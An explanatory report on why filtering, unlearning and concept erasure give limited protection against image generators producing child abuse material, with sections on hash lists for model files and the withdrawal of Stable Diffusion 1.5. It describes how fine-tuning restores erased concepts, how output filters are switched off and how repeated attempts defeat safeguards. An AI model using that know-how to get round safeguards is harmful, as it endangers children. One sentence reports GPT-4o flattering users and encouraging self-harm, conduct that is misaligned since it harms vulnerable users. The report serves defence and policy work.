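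Large generators mostly don't copy their training pictures, because their training stops long before copying would begin. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. The models produced no copies at first, and the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of photographs. If this holds for larger sets, a model trained on a billion pictures needs 100,000 times as many training steps to start copying as one trained on 10,000.

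Marion and Wu call the question of why large models don't memorise "largely resolved". Their own experiments used at most 16,384 pictures, and they acknowledge that some findings may not carry over to larger models and datasets.

The rule describes a dataset as a whole, but some pictures are exceptions because a model memorises them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had to generate 175 million images with early diffusion models, which start from noise, to find about 50 memorised ones. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) works with 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorised and ten that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised. The true numbers may be higher, since these are only the cases researchers have found, but 74 is a tiny fraction of the billions of images in LAION-5B.

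Some newer generators memorise more. Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training images from one such model, 36 from another and 5 from a third. The 698 can't be compared directly with Carlini's 50, because the methods and training sets were different, but these recoveries show that the reassuring results for diffusion models don't apply to every image generator.

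Diffusion models memorise concepts from their training images much more strongly than exact pixels, according to *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety test of AI models. Six open-source models, for example, tended to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark, which appears on many different photographs. Deleting any one of those photographs would do little to prevent this.

Models may memorise abuse images more often than these counts suggest, because the same images circulate for years. If a picture appears 1,000 times in a corpus, the model trains on it 1,000 times as often as on a picture that appears once. In a report on LAION-5B, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, Thiel warns that repeated copies reinforce the images of specific victims.

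Hash matching is well suited to this problem because the images that circulate most are also the most likely to be on a list. But the matching has to be perceptual, because a model learns nearly the same thing from a resized copy as from the original.

### How models combine what they have learned

A generator learns from captions which visual features go with which words. Because the same word appears with different words across many captions, the model learns to apply that word's features in many settings, including some that never occurred in training. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies how to combine separate models, gives the example of an oil painting of your own dog. No training set contains that painting, but a set of dog photographs and a set of oil paintings together supply the subject and the style.

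Researchers call this composition, and they can test it by leaving certain combinations out of the training data. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, trained a small model on handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 appeared only in thin strokes, while 5 to 9 appeared in both thin and thick ones. The model could then draw thick versions of 0 to 4, although it had never had an example of one. (Its design deliberately encouraged this kind of transfer.)

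*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes a larger test, in which models were trained on only some combinations of visual features and then had to produce the missing ones. The number of combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. This makes it harder to prevent a model from producing a combination by removing it from a web-scale corpus, because the billions of remaining images contain an enormous variety of others. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also reports evidence that trained models already encode combinations absent from their training data, provided that the data included the individual concepts.

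Models do not always combine concepts reliably. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), none of the models tested could dependably combine objects with the relations between them. But the study tested whether models could recognise these combinations, not whether they could draw them, and a generator that succeeds only sometimes may still be dangerous.

The most direct evidence on filtering comes from Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*. They trained versions of the same image model on collections that differed in size and in the share of pictures a safety classifier had flagged for content such as nudity, violence or weapons. They then generated 10,000 images with each version, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

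A model trained on the original data, 1.2% of which was flagged, produced unsafe outputs 20.6% of the time. Removing every flagged picture lowered this only to 16.6%, and removing everything that any of four classifiers flagged lowered it to 13.6%. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed can't easily explain the remainder, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the pictures that had passed the original filter.

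Friedrich and colleagues think the model was composing unsafe pictures from safe ones. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and didn't observe it directly, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Classifier errors probably don't explain much of the result either, since ordinary prompts produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time. The experiment included no illegal material, so its percentages don't directly measure how often a model would produce abuse images.

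### What the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed

The title of the Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement says that AI image generators were "Trained on Child Abuse". This is true in that the corpus contained copies of abuse images, but readers could easily take it to mean that the models got their capability from those copies.

Thiel was more careful, writing in his report that abuse material in the training data does not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond the model's existing ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that it "likely does still exert influence". In the interview with Hendrix, he described the models as "really good at combining concepts". He blamed several decisions that together led to early versions of Stable Diffusion being trained on abuse images, ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

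According to Thiel's abstract, the audit aimed to measure how large a role abuse material had played in training, but counting images could not show that. Someone would have to train one model with the abuse images and one without, then test what each could produce, which no ordinary laboratory could lawfully do.

Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 flagged pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of nearly 8 million, and unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The share of flagged pictures therefore mattered more than their number. The 3,226 suspected entries made up about 0.00006% of LAION-5B, roughly one ten-thousandth of the smallest nonzero share in the experiment. This indirect evidence suggests that the entries probably added little to the general capability. But they were direct examples of the harmful combination, and some appeared repeatedly, so they may have had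 more influence than their share suggests.

### Removing every picture of a child

If composition is the main problem, a developer has to remove one of the concepts the model combines from its training data. Thorn and the non-governmental organisation All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Removing a whole subject, called concept filtering, is a far larger intervention than hash matching because nearly all the pictures it removes are innocent.

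*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, was the first study to assess whether filtering images of children out of training data works. The researchers filtered out children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Removing all people would be safer still. An earlier model trained without pictures of people could not generate people, but few users would want such a model.

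The team first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best method, which checked both the image and its caption, found 93.9% of them. Missing the other 6% would mean missing millions of pictures in a dataset of billions. The method also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children. Checking the roughly 2 billion pictures in LAION's English-language collection one at a time would take 10 to 476 years, depending on the method, although a company with many processors could do it faster.

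The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another, in the same way, on those left after filtering. Filtering left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one.

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test whether the models produced abuse material, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like abuse material, it combines a child with a second concept that the model can learn from pictures of adults. Glasses also change a person's appearance and can make a child harder to identify as a child. Human raters judged whether each output showed a child wearing glasses.

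### Counting the attempts

Someone misusing a generator can try again, so the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of safety. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
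|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

A defence that lowers the rate from 10% to 1% prevents nine out of ten successes, but it only raises the number of attempts needed from 29 to 299. If each picture takes five seconds, the wait grows from about two and a half minutes to 25. For small values of *r*, the number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by *r*, so even a thousandfold reduction in *r* may not stop someone who can leave a computer running.

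Creţu and colleagues, using the 95% figure, found that the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to produce an image of a child wearing glasses, which implies a success rate of between 22% and 24%. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that this is up to about 10 more attempts than without filtering. Creţu told Koltermann that this was "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

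Filtering also made the children look older, though on average they still looked like children. Raters put their average age at about 15 with the filtered models, compared with 7 or 8 without filtering.

The number of attempts depends on a generous definition of success. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. An offender who wanted a more convincing picture would need more attempts, with or without the filter.

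It took fewer attempts with the larger dataset than with the smaller one. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect even less at industrial scale, because filters would miss more pictures of children and the models would be better at combining concepts. That is plausible, but they compared only two datasets, and the larger one consisted entirely of pictures with faces.

How well glasses stand in for abuse is harder to judge. Abuse material is more complex, and the test covered only clothed children whose faces were visible. A model might be less able to compose the real combination, in which case filtering could protect more than the study suggests. Creţu and colleagues chose the stand-in because they thought it would behave similarly, but they say they cannot confirm this. The test is therefore more reliable for showing that a defence is weak than that it is strong. If filtering can't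 stop a model from making a simple combination of a child and an everyday object, there is little reason to rely on filtering alone to prevent abuse material.

### Why perfect filtering does not protect open-weight models

Better detection might catch the pictures that filters miss, but it would not stop people who have the weights from adding the concept back through fine-tuning. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, the models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also did not significantly affect how well people could adapt a model to show a particular child.

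To see what perfect filtering would achieve, the researchers chose a concept that was certainly absent from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This was Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the model was trained. The model could not produce Sprigatito from its name or from descriptions. After the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

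The failure before fine-tuning suggests that a complete filter might prevent direct misuse of closed models, whose users cannot usually change the weights. But an invented creature is an easy case for filtering. A model trained on adults, dolls and cartoons already has much of what it needs to draw a child, whereas it can infer very little about a creature's appearance from the word "Sprigatito".

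Creţu and colleagues express the total effort as *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*, where *t*₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, *t*₂ the time per attempt and *Q* the number of attempts. Filtering raises *Q*, but to protect an open-weight model, a defence would also have to make *t*₁ about as long as training a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning takes far less time than that. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

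Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the effect of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the model became better at drawing. Models trained on more flagged pictures also produced more unsafe outputs after fine-tuning and remained less safe than the filtered one, so the filtering still had some effect.

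### What filtering does to harmless pictures

Concept filtering removes a much larger share of a dataset than hash matching does. The filter removed 27% of the pictures in the smaller dataset, although only about 7% showed children. LAION's removal of 2,236 links affected fewer than one in 2 million entries.

Pictures of children also show other things, so removing them changes what a model learns about those things. The model trained on the larger dataset after filtering was less likely to produce a playground when asked for one, and more of its pictures of women looked like paintings. Filtering either dataset also made the women produced for the word "mother" look older. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems and caused others.

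These findings seem to contradict Friedrich and colleagues, who found that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. But the two studies removed different things, and Friedrich's filter took out only 1.2% of the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues also measured quality with overall scores. Creţu and colleagues saw few significant changes in their overall score too, and found the distortions only when they examined particular words. A developer who checks only an overall score may therefore miss changes to individual concepts.

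Rajan and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of this loss. Their model also trains on unwanted pictures, but stores what it learns about the unwanted subjects in a separate part, which the developer removes before use. In a test that treated dogs as safe and 869 other categories as unsafe, the model produced almost none of the unsafe subjects and drew dogs at least as accurately as one trained only on dogs. This can't help with abuse material, because developers aren't allowed to train on it. It might help with lawful adult content, but the researchers tested it on harmless substitutes, and someone with the weights might still be able to teach the model the removed subjects again.

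### The case for filtering anyway

The strongest reason to remove abuse images is that victims have an interest in no company using a record of their abuse to build a product, even if no output ever resembles it. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that when someone never consented to the use of their personal data, removing it may be a sufficient remedy, whatever the model can still infer. Removing an abuse image before training does prevent this particular harm. Fortune reported that the Stanford researchers also thought using the images reinforced the earlier abuse of victims who appeared several times.

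Removing the images also lowers the risk that a model will memorise one and reproduce a real child's abuse. Together, these reasons justify hash matching for every training corpus, especially as it removes so few pictures.

The case for concept filtering is weaker because it rests on the difficulty filtering adds. Fine-tuning an open-weight model removes that difficulty. For a closed model, there is a good argument for removing at least some sexual content, because Friedrich and colleagues found that nudity and sexual content responded more strongly to the training data than any other category. But this is not a complete solution. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images its filter rated most likely to be sexual, and Creţu and colleagues note that researchers later showed the model could still produce explicit pictures.

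Even a small increase in difficulty may help when a company can monitor how people use its model, because each extra attempt gives the company another chance to detect abuse. Suppose a service detected one abusive attempt in ten. Someone who needed two attempts would escape detection 81% of the time, compared with 28% for someone who needed 12. Offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The company can't monitor attempts once people run the model on their own computers.

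## Removing data or a concept from a trained model

A company may discover abuse images in its training data only after it has trained a model on them. Deleting the files does not change the model's weights. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for deletion that do quite different things, though they are often all called "unlearning".

The most thorough method is to remove the items from the corpus and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", though Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because they think it overstates what retraining achieves. Retraining is very expensive because the developer discards all the earlier training.

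Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the removed item. Under the definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), unlearning is exact if training on a dataset and then unlearning an item produces the same probability distribution of models as training on the dataset without that item. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Software feeds in the examples in random order, so even two runs on identical data produce different weights.

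Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to make the model similar to a retrained one. Some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it is probabilistic and depends on assumptions that real models may not meet. Nearly all of these methods were designed for classifiers rather than generative models.

Concept erasure targets a subject, such as a cartoon character or an artist's style, rather than particular training items. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into three groups. Some train the model further, some calculate a change to the weights in one step, and some leave the weights alone and steer the model away from the concept each time it makes a picture. Output filtering checks each finished picture and blocks unwanted ones before the user sees them.

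| Approach | What changes | Does it remove anything from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or exact unlearning | the developer gets new weights | yes, everything learned from the deleted item |
| Approximate unlearning | the existing weights | it is meant to, but without certainty |
| Concept erasure that edits the model | the existing weights | perhaps partly; the concept may be recoverable |
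| Concept erasure during generation | how the model makes each picture | no |
| Output filtering | which pictures reach the user | no |

A method described as "erasing" a concept may not remove it from the model. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents a way of "erasing" Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob that doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the method.

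### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues also propose a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models are trained independently, so an item can influence only the model trained on its shard. To answer a question, the system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model for that shard, without the item. With 100 shards, this takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining.

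The developer can also add each shard's data in slices and save the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the last weights saved before training on the item. For a single deletion, this saves at most a third of the remaining work on average.

In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of pictures of digits. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the right label was among the model's top five predictions 19 percentage points less often.

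The amount of retraining that SISA avoids depends on how many shards contain a deleted item. If *K* deleted items are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected share of shards with at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ. *K* would be 2,236 if a developer had used SISA to train a generator on all 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B and then had to delete the items that LAION removed.

| Number of shards | Pictures per shard | Shards to retrain | Retraining avoided |
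|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 293 million | practically all | practically none |
| 100 | 58.5 million | practically all | practically none |
| 1,000 | 5.85 million | 89% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 585,000 | 20% | 80% |

With 100 shards, each would hold about 22 of the 2,236 items to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only if there are, on average, fewer than three deletions per shard, so this many deletions would require at least 746 shards. But even on their simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points when they used more than 20 shards.

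With 10,000 shards the saving would be large, but each model would learn from only about a quarter as many pictures as there were in the smaller of Creţu and colleagues' two datasets. The developer would also have to combine 10,000 generators. No method for doing this is as simple as having classifiers vote on a label, and running every model for each request would be very slow.

The table's figures also apply only if the developer deletes everything at once. With 1,000 shards, deleting the items one at a time would require 2,236 small retrainings, which together take more than twice the work of one full retraining. Because hotlines add to their lists every day, the developer would have to delete in batches, and newly listed images would keep influencing the model until the next batch.

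Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the items most likely to need deletion in a few shards. This could work for abuse material, because LAION's software had rated nearly all the matched images as likely to be sexual. But a developer who can identify the risky images before training would usually do better to leave them out. SISA also has to be set up before training, so it can't help with models already trained without it.

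### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Even deleting the data perfectly would leave most of the problem unsolved, because a generator can combine what it learned from other pictures. For this reason, Mansi and colleagues call full retraining on cleaned data "both expensive and often ineffective."

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has come to mean both removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing certain outputs. A developer can achieve either without the other. A model retrained without certain pictures may still produce similar ones, and a model may have learned from a picture even if it never reproduces it.

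Their Spider-Man example shows how hard it is to suppress an output by removing data. As with Mickey Mouse, removing only the copyrighted pictures would not be enough. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue clothing and the human form might work, but the model would lose far more than Spider-Man. For abuse material, the narrow option is deleting the files on a hash list, while removing every picture of a child is close to the broad option.

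A filter can suppress a concept, such as Spider-Man, only if some part of the system has learned to recognise it. OpenAI, for example, trained its classifier for abuse images on restricted material from NCMEC's past cases. Such a classifier is much less dangerous than a generator trained on the same images because it cannot generate images. But a company that uses one cannot say that no part of its system has learned from abuse material.

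Removal and suppression also help different people. A victim who objects to a company using a picture of their abuse needs removal, which a filter does not provide. Suppression matters more for preventing new abuse images, including images of children who never appeared in the training data. A developer who has trained on abuse material therefore has reason to do both.

Neither removing data nor removing a concept fully addresses pictures that users supply. Bogen and colleagues note that a user can include removed information in a request, and the model can then use it as if it had never been removed. Deleting training data would not stop people from uploading existing abuse material and altering it with AI tools, though a service could check uploads against a hash list.

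### How well concept erasure works

Erasing a concept takes much less computing time than retraining. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) timed seven methods on a single graphics processor. The fastest took less than a minute, most of the others took under two and a half hours, and one took 476 hours.

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects such as dogs and bicycles. They erased an object, asked the model for it in several ways, and generated 30 images for each prompt. A classifier then checked whether the object appeared.

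The most successful method kept the object out of 98.6% of images when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% when the prompt described it at length without naming it. Erasure still reduced how often the object appeared in response to these descriptions, from 77% of images to about 30%, but most people would not call an object that appears that often "erased".

Three of the five methods redirect the concept to an unrelated one, so a request for a dog produces something else. The model may still have much of what it learned about how dogs look. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially.

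Moon and colleagues used about 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, which is closer to the variety of real users' requests. They also checked whether the model could still draw things closely related to the erased concept. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the seven methods.

| Type of concept | Images showing the concept, before | After erasure | Related things drawn correctly, before | After erasure |
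|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 63% | 0.1% to 9% | 48% | 10% to 43% |
| Artists' styles | 64% | 4% to 41% | 70% | 13% to 70% |
| Characters and other intellectual property | 68% | 3% to 35% | 58% | 20% to 55% |

Celebrities were the easiest to erase, perhaps because a person's name refers to one face. The figures for styles and characters are approximate, since the software that detected these concepts was right only about 83% of the time. Both benchmarks found broad categories of unsafe content hardest to erase. Moon and colleagues suspect that this is because so many different words relate to these categories, which suggests that abuse material would also be hard to erase.

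The methods that erased the most also tended to damage the model more. Receler erased styles and characters most thoroughly, but after it erased the cartoon character Pikachu, the model drew a recognisable banana in only one of ten attempts, down from eight. The method seems to have removed some of what the model needed to draw other yellow things.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports a similar result for cats. After Receler erased "cat", software recognised a cat in 5% of the images that were supposed to show one, down from 100%. But recognition of tigers also fell from 100% to 27%, and of lynxes from 94% to 12%. Another method kept recognition of tigers at 94%, but the software still recognised cats in 14% of images and kittens in 29%. Neither method affected houses or hot-air balloons, so a test on unrelated objects would have missed the damage.

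It is hard to predict which neighbouring concepts will be damaged. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, show a case in which erasing the Griffon Bruxellois, a small dog breed, spoiled pictures of the affenpinscher but not of the Australian cattle dog. They say nobody had studied this kind of damage systematically before. For abuse material, the neighbouring concepts would presumably include ordinary pictures of children. A company should expect damage to those pictures, though it might reasonably accept it.

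Newer methods may erase concepts with less damage to the model's other output. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that its method, CeFlune, raised the share of images without the target concept from 14% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 31% to 97% in the newer Stable Diffusion 3. A score for how well images match their prompts fell by less than 5% in both models. A competing method erased the concepts completely from the older model, but the score fell by 45%. The developers of CeFlune ran these tests themselves, and the score is an average, which can hide larger drops on some prompts.

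Mansi and colleagues say results are hard to compare because developers test their methods with different data and settings. Their software runs 12 published methods under the same conditions, which revealed large trade-offs between erasure and image quality that separate tests had obscured. Nearly all of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is a weaker guide to current generators.

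### Erased concepts can come back

The tests above mostly assume a user who can only type requests. Someone who has the weights can train the model further, which can bring back erased concepts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this, much of it from language models. Researchers have repeatedly undone unlearning with a modest amount of extra training, even when the method was designed to resist it. Developers often report that their defences hold up well, but outside testers have broken them with far less effort than those reports suggest.

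Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make misuse harder. They see more promise in filtering data before training, because it is harder to restore technical knowledge to a model that never learned it. But filtering has worked best for whole scientific fields. Creţu and colleagues found that people could quickly teach an image generator about children even when its training data had been filtered to exclude them. A concept that a model learned before it was removed should be no harder to restore.

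Output filters are even weaker for open-weight models, because anyone running the model can switch them off. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. Concept erasure and filtering therefore offer the least protection on the models most often used to make this material.

### Why removal is hard to prove

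A hash match can show that a file is in a dataset, but there is no comparable test for whether a capability has been removed from a model. Comparing hashes of the weights before and after unlearning would show only that the weights had changed.

Even proving that one particular file had no influence on a model is difficult. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model, so it is impossible to tell from the finished weights alone whether a particular item was in the training data. The paper argues that a record of how the weights changed during training can't prove that the item was absent either.

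The same argument undermines the usual definition of approximate unlearning, which requires only that the model be close to a retrained one. If training without the item could have produced the existing model, the developer could claim to have unlearned the item without changing anything. The paper concludes that a developer can only offer evidence that it followed a particular procedure.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses cryptography to make such evidence much stronger. The developer first proves that it trained the model on a certain dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the new dataset does not contain the item. The paper demonstrates this for simple statistical models and neural networks.

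Such a proof could be valuable to a victim, who would no longer have to take a company's word that it had stopped using a picture. But it covers only the exact item in the request, so a resized copy would count as a different item. It also covers only what went into the model, so the model could still produce similar pictures.

To check whether a capability is gone, a tester has to try to make the model use it. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts all fail. With 95% confidence, this rules out only success rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The test therefore gives little assurance that a user who makes as many attempts will also fail.

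The result also applies only to the kinds of request tested. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, requests that named the objects produced them in 1.4% of images, while requests that described them did so in about 30%, so a tester who used only names would have missed the higher rate. American law forbids running such a test with abuse material, so testers there must use harmless substitutes or inspect the model without generating images.

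### What a company can do in its own service

These measures are more useful when a company keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service. Users then can't remove the filter or train the model further unless the company lets them. The company can also combine methods, which helps because each fails in some cases.

Concept erasure reduces how often the model produces harmful pictures. If it lowered the rate from 50% of abusive attempts to 5%, the output filter would have a tenth as many pictures to catch. The filter could compare each picture's perceptual hash with those of known harmful images, in case the model had memorised one, and use a classifier to detect new harmful pictures.

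A filter in a service can use a fairly loose threshold, because if it blocks a harmless picture, the user can try again. The company should review a blocked picture before reporting anyone, to avoid a large number of false reports like Amazon's.

The company can also count blocked pictures per account, as Apple planned to do with matches. If the filter catches nine out of ten abuse images, it would block nine, on average, before letting one through, and each of those nine would be evidence about the user. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, because a filter that misses one picture will probably miss others like it.

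Moon and colleagues present unlearning as an alternative to safety filters, which users can circumvent, but their results suggest that it works better when used in addition to filters. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will improve much soon, and warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They suggest that regulators could instead ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove specific data and suppress related outputs.

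A company that runs its own service can also achieve exact removal without SISA by waiting until it trains its next model. It can delete newly listed files from its corpus, train the next model on the cleaned data and switch off the old one. Since companies replace their models regularly, the extra cost may be small. Until the old model is switched off, it would still carry the influence of the deleted files, and the company would have to rely on suppression.

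A company can quickly withdraw a model that it alone controls. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

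## Finding and withdrawing harmful models

Most people download open-weight models from a few large websites, called model hosts. A host can take down a weights file much as a platform takes down an image, although it can't remove the copies that people already have. It first has to recognise the harmful files, including new ones.

### What the hash of a model file can recognise

A cryptographic hash works on a weights file the same way it works on an image. If a host removes a model and someone uploads the identical file under another name, the hashes will match, so the host can identify the copy without running the model.

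Any change to a model file produces a new hash. People routinely convert weights to other formats to suit their software, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A converted copy may behave almost exactly like the original, but a host that compares hashes will treat it as a new file.

Perceptual hashes largely solve this problem for pictures, but an equivalent for models would be much less useful. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model may have very similar weights even if only one is harmful, while two harmful models fine-tuned from different base models may have nearly unrelated weights.

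Many of the files on these sites are small add-ons, called adaptors, rather than whole models. People make them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose one layer of the base model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. The adaptor might store two narrow grids, one of 1,000 by 10 and one of 10 by 1,000. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid of changes, which the software adds to the layer. The adaptor stores 20,000 numbers for that layer, or 2% of the original million.

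Adaptors may be only a few megabytes in size, so offenders can easily exchange them. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that some offenders make adaptors that target a particular child. Each newly trained adaptor has a hash that is not yet on any list.

### Who keeps lists of model hashes

At least one organisation, Thorn, shares a list of this kind. It publishes progress reports from companies that have signed its child safety principles (Thorn, 2025). In one, Invoke, which makes image-generation software, said it used Thorn's hash list to block problematic models. Civitai, a large host of image models, said it kept an internal hash database to stop people from re-uploading removed models. In its summaries, Thorn does not give the size of its list or explain how it verifies the entries.

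The hotlines' hash lists appear to cover only images and videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes the foundation's list this way, and its *Generative AI Model Providers* offers AI companies the same list for checking user uploads. Nothing public indicates that NCMEC or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection shares hashes of models either.

A list of hashes shared among hosts would help because models banned by one host move to another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face could have used Civitai's hashes to recognise any identical copies.

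But the host would also have had to want to remove the models, and hosts may disagree about models that imitate real people. They should agree more easily on models made to produce child abuse images, so a shared list could reasonably start with those.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-known withdrawal involved Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose model that Runway released in October 2022. The model built on Runway's work with a research group at the University of Munich, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. Thiel's 2023 report on LAION-5B included recommendations for hosts as well as dataset builders. According to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database, the report called for the withdrawal of models based on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards.

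The model nevertheless stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In the summer of 2024, David Evan Harris and David Willner asked hosts why they still offered it. Their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reports that people were then downloading it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times a month. Hugging Face did not answer the question directly, but said it did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version of the model.

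On 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. According to ABC News, Runway told reporters it had withdrawn the model itself, as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Harris had contacted Runway with questions only days earlier, and these probably had some influence, but Runway did not say so.

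The removal had a limited effect. A copy uploaded by other users was on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days later. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. These must be counts for a recent period, since a running total could not have fallen. One person can also download a file many times, so the number of users may be lower. The removal may partly explain the decline from 6 million, but by then people also had newer models to choose from.

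In this case, a hash alone would not have kept the model off the site. Hugging Face could easily have recognised an identical copy, but Runway had described the withdrawal as routine housekeeping, and Hugging Face had never said that it banned the model.

Other hosts kept the model too. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a November 2024 case study, found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had removed it. Civitai told Harris and Willner it did not know what data the developers had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn had already reported such evidence. Its case study says version 1.5 was still offenders' most popular base model, usually in versions trained further on adult sexual content. Each of those versions has its own hash, so a host that blocked only the original file would have missed them.

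### Should a host remove a model for its training or its capability?

Thorn argues that hosts should remove models trained on abuse material, including version 1.5 and its derivatives, and restore them only after someone has rebuilt them without that material. It reasons that the abuse images shaped the weights, and therefore everything the model produces, including harmless pictures. This is a strong argument on behalf of the victims, but a weaker one about preventing new abuse images, because a rebuilt model might still be able to compose them.

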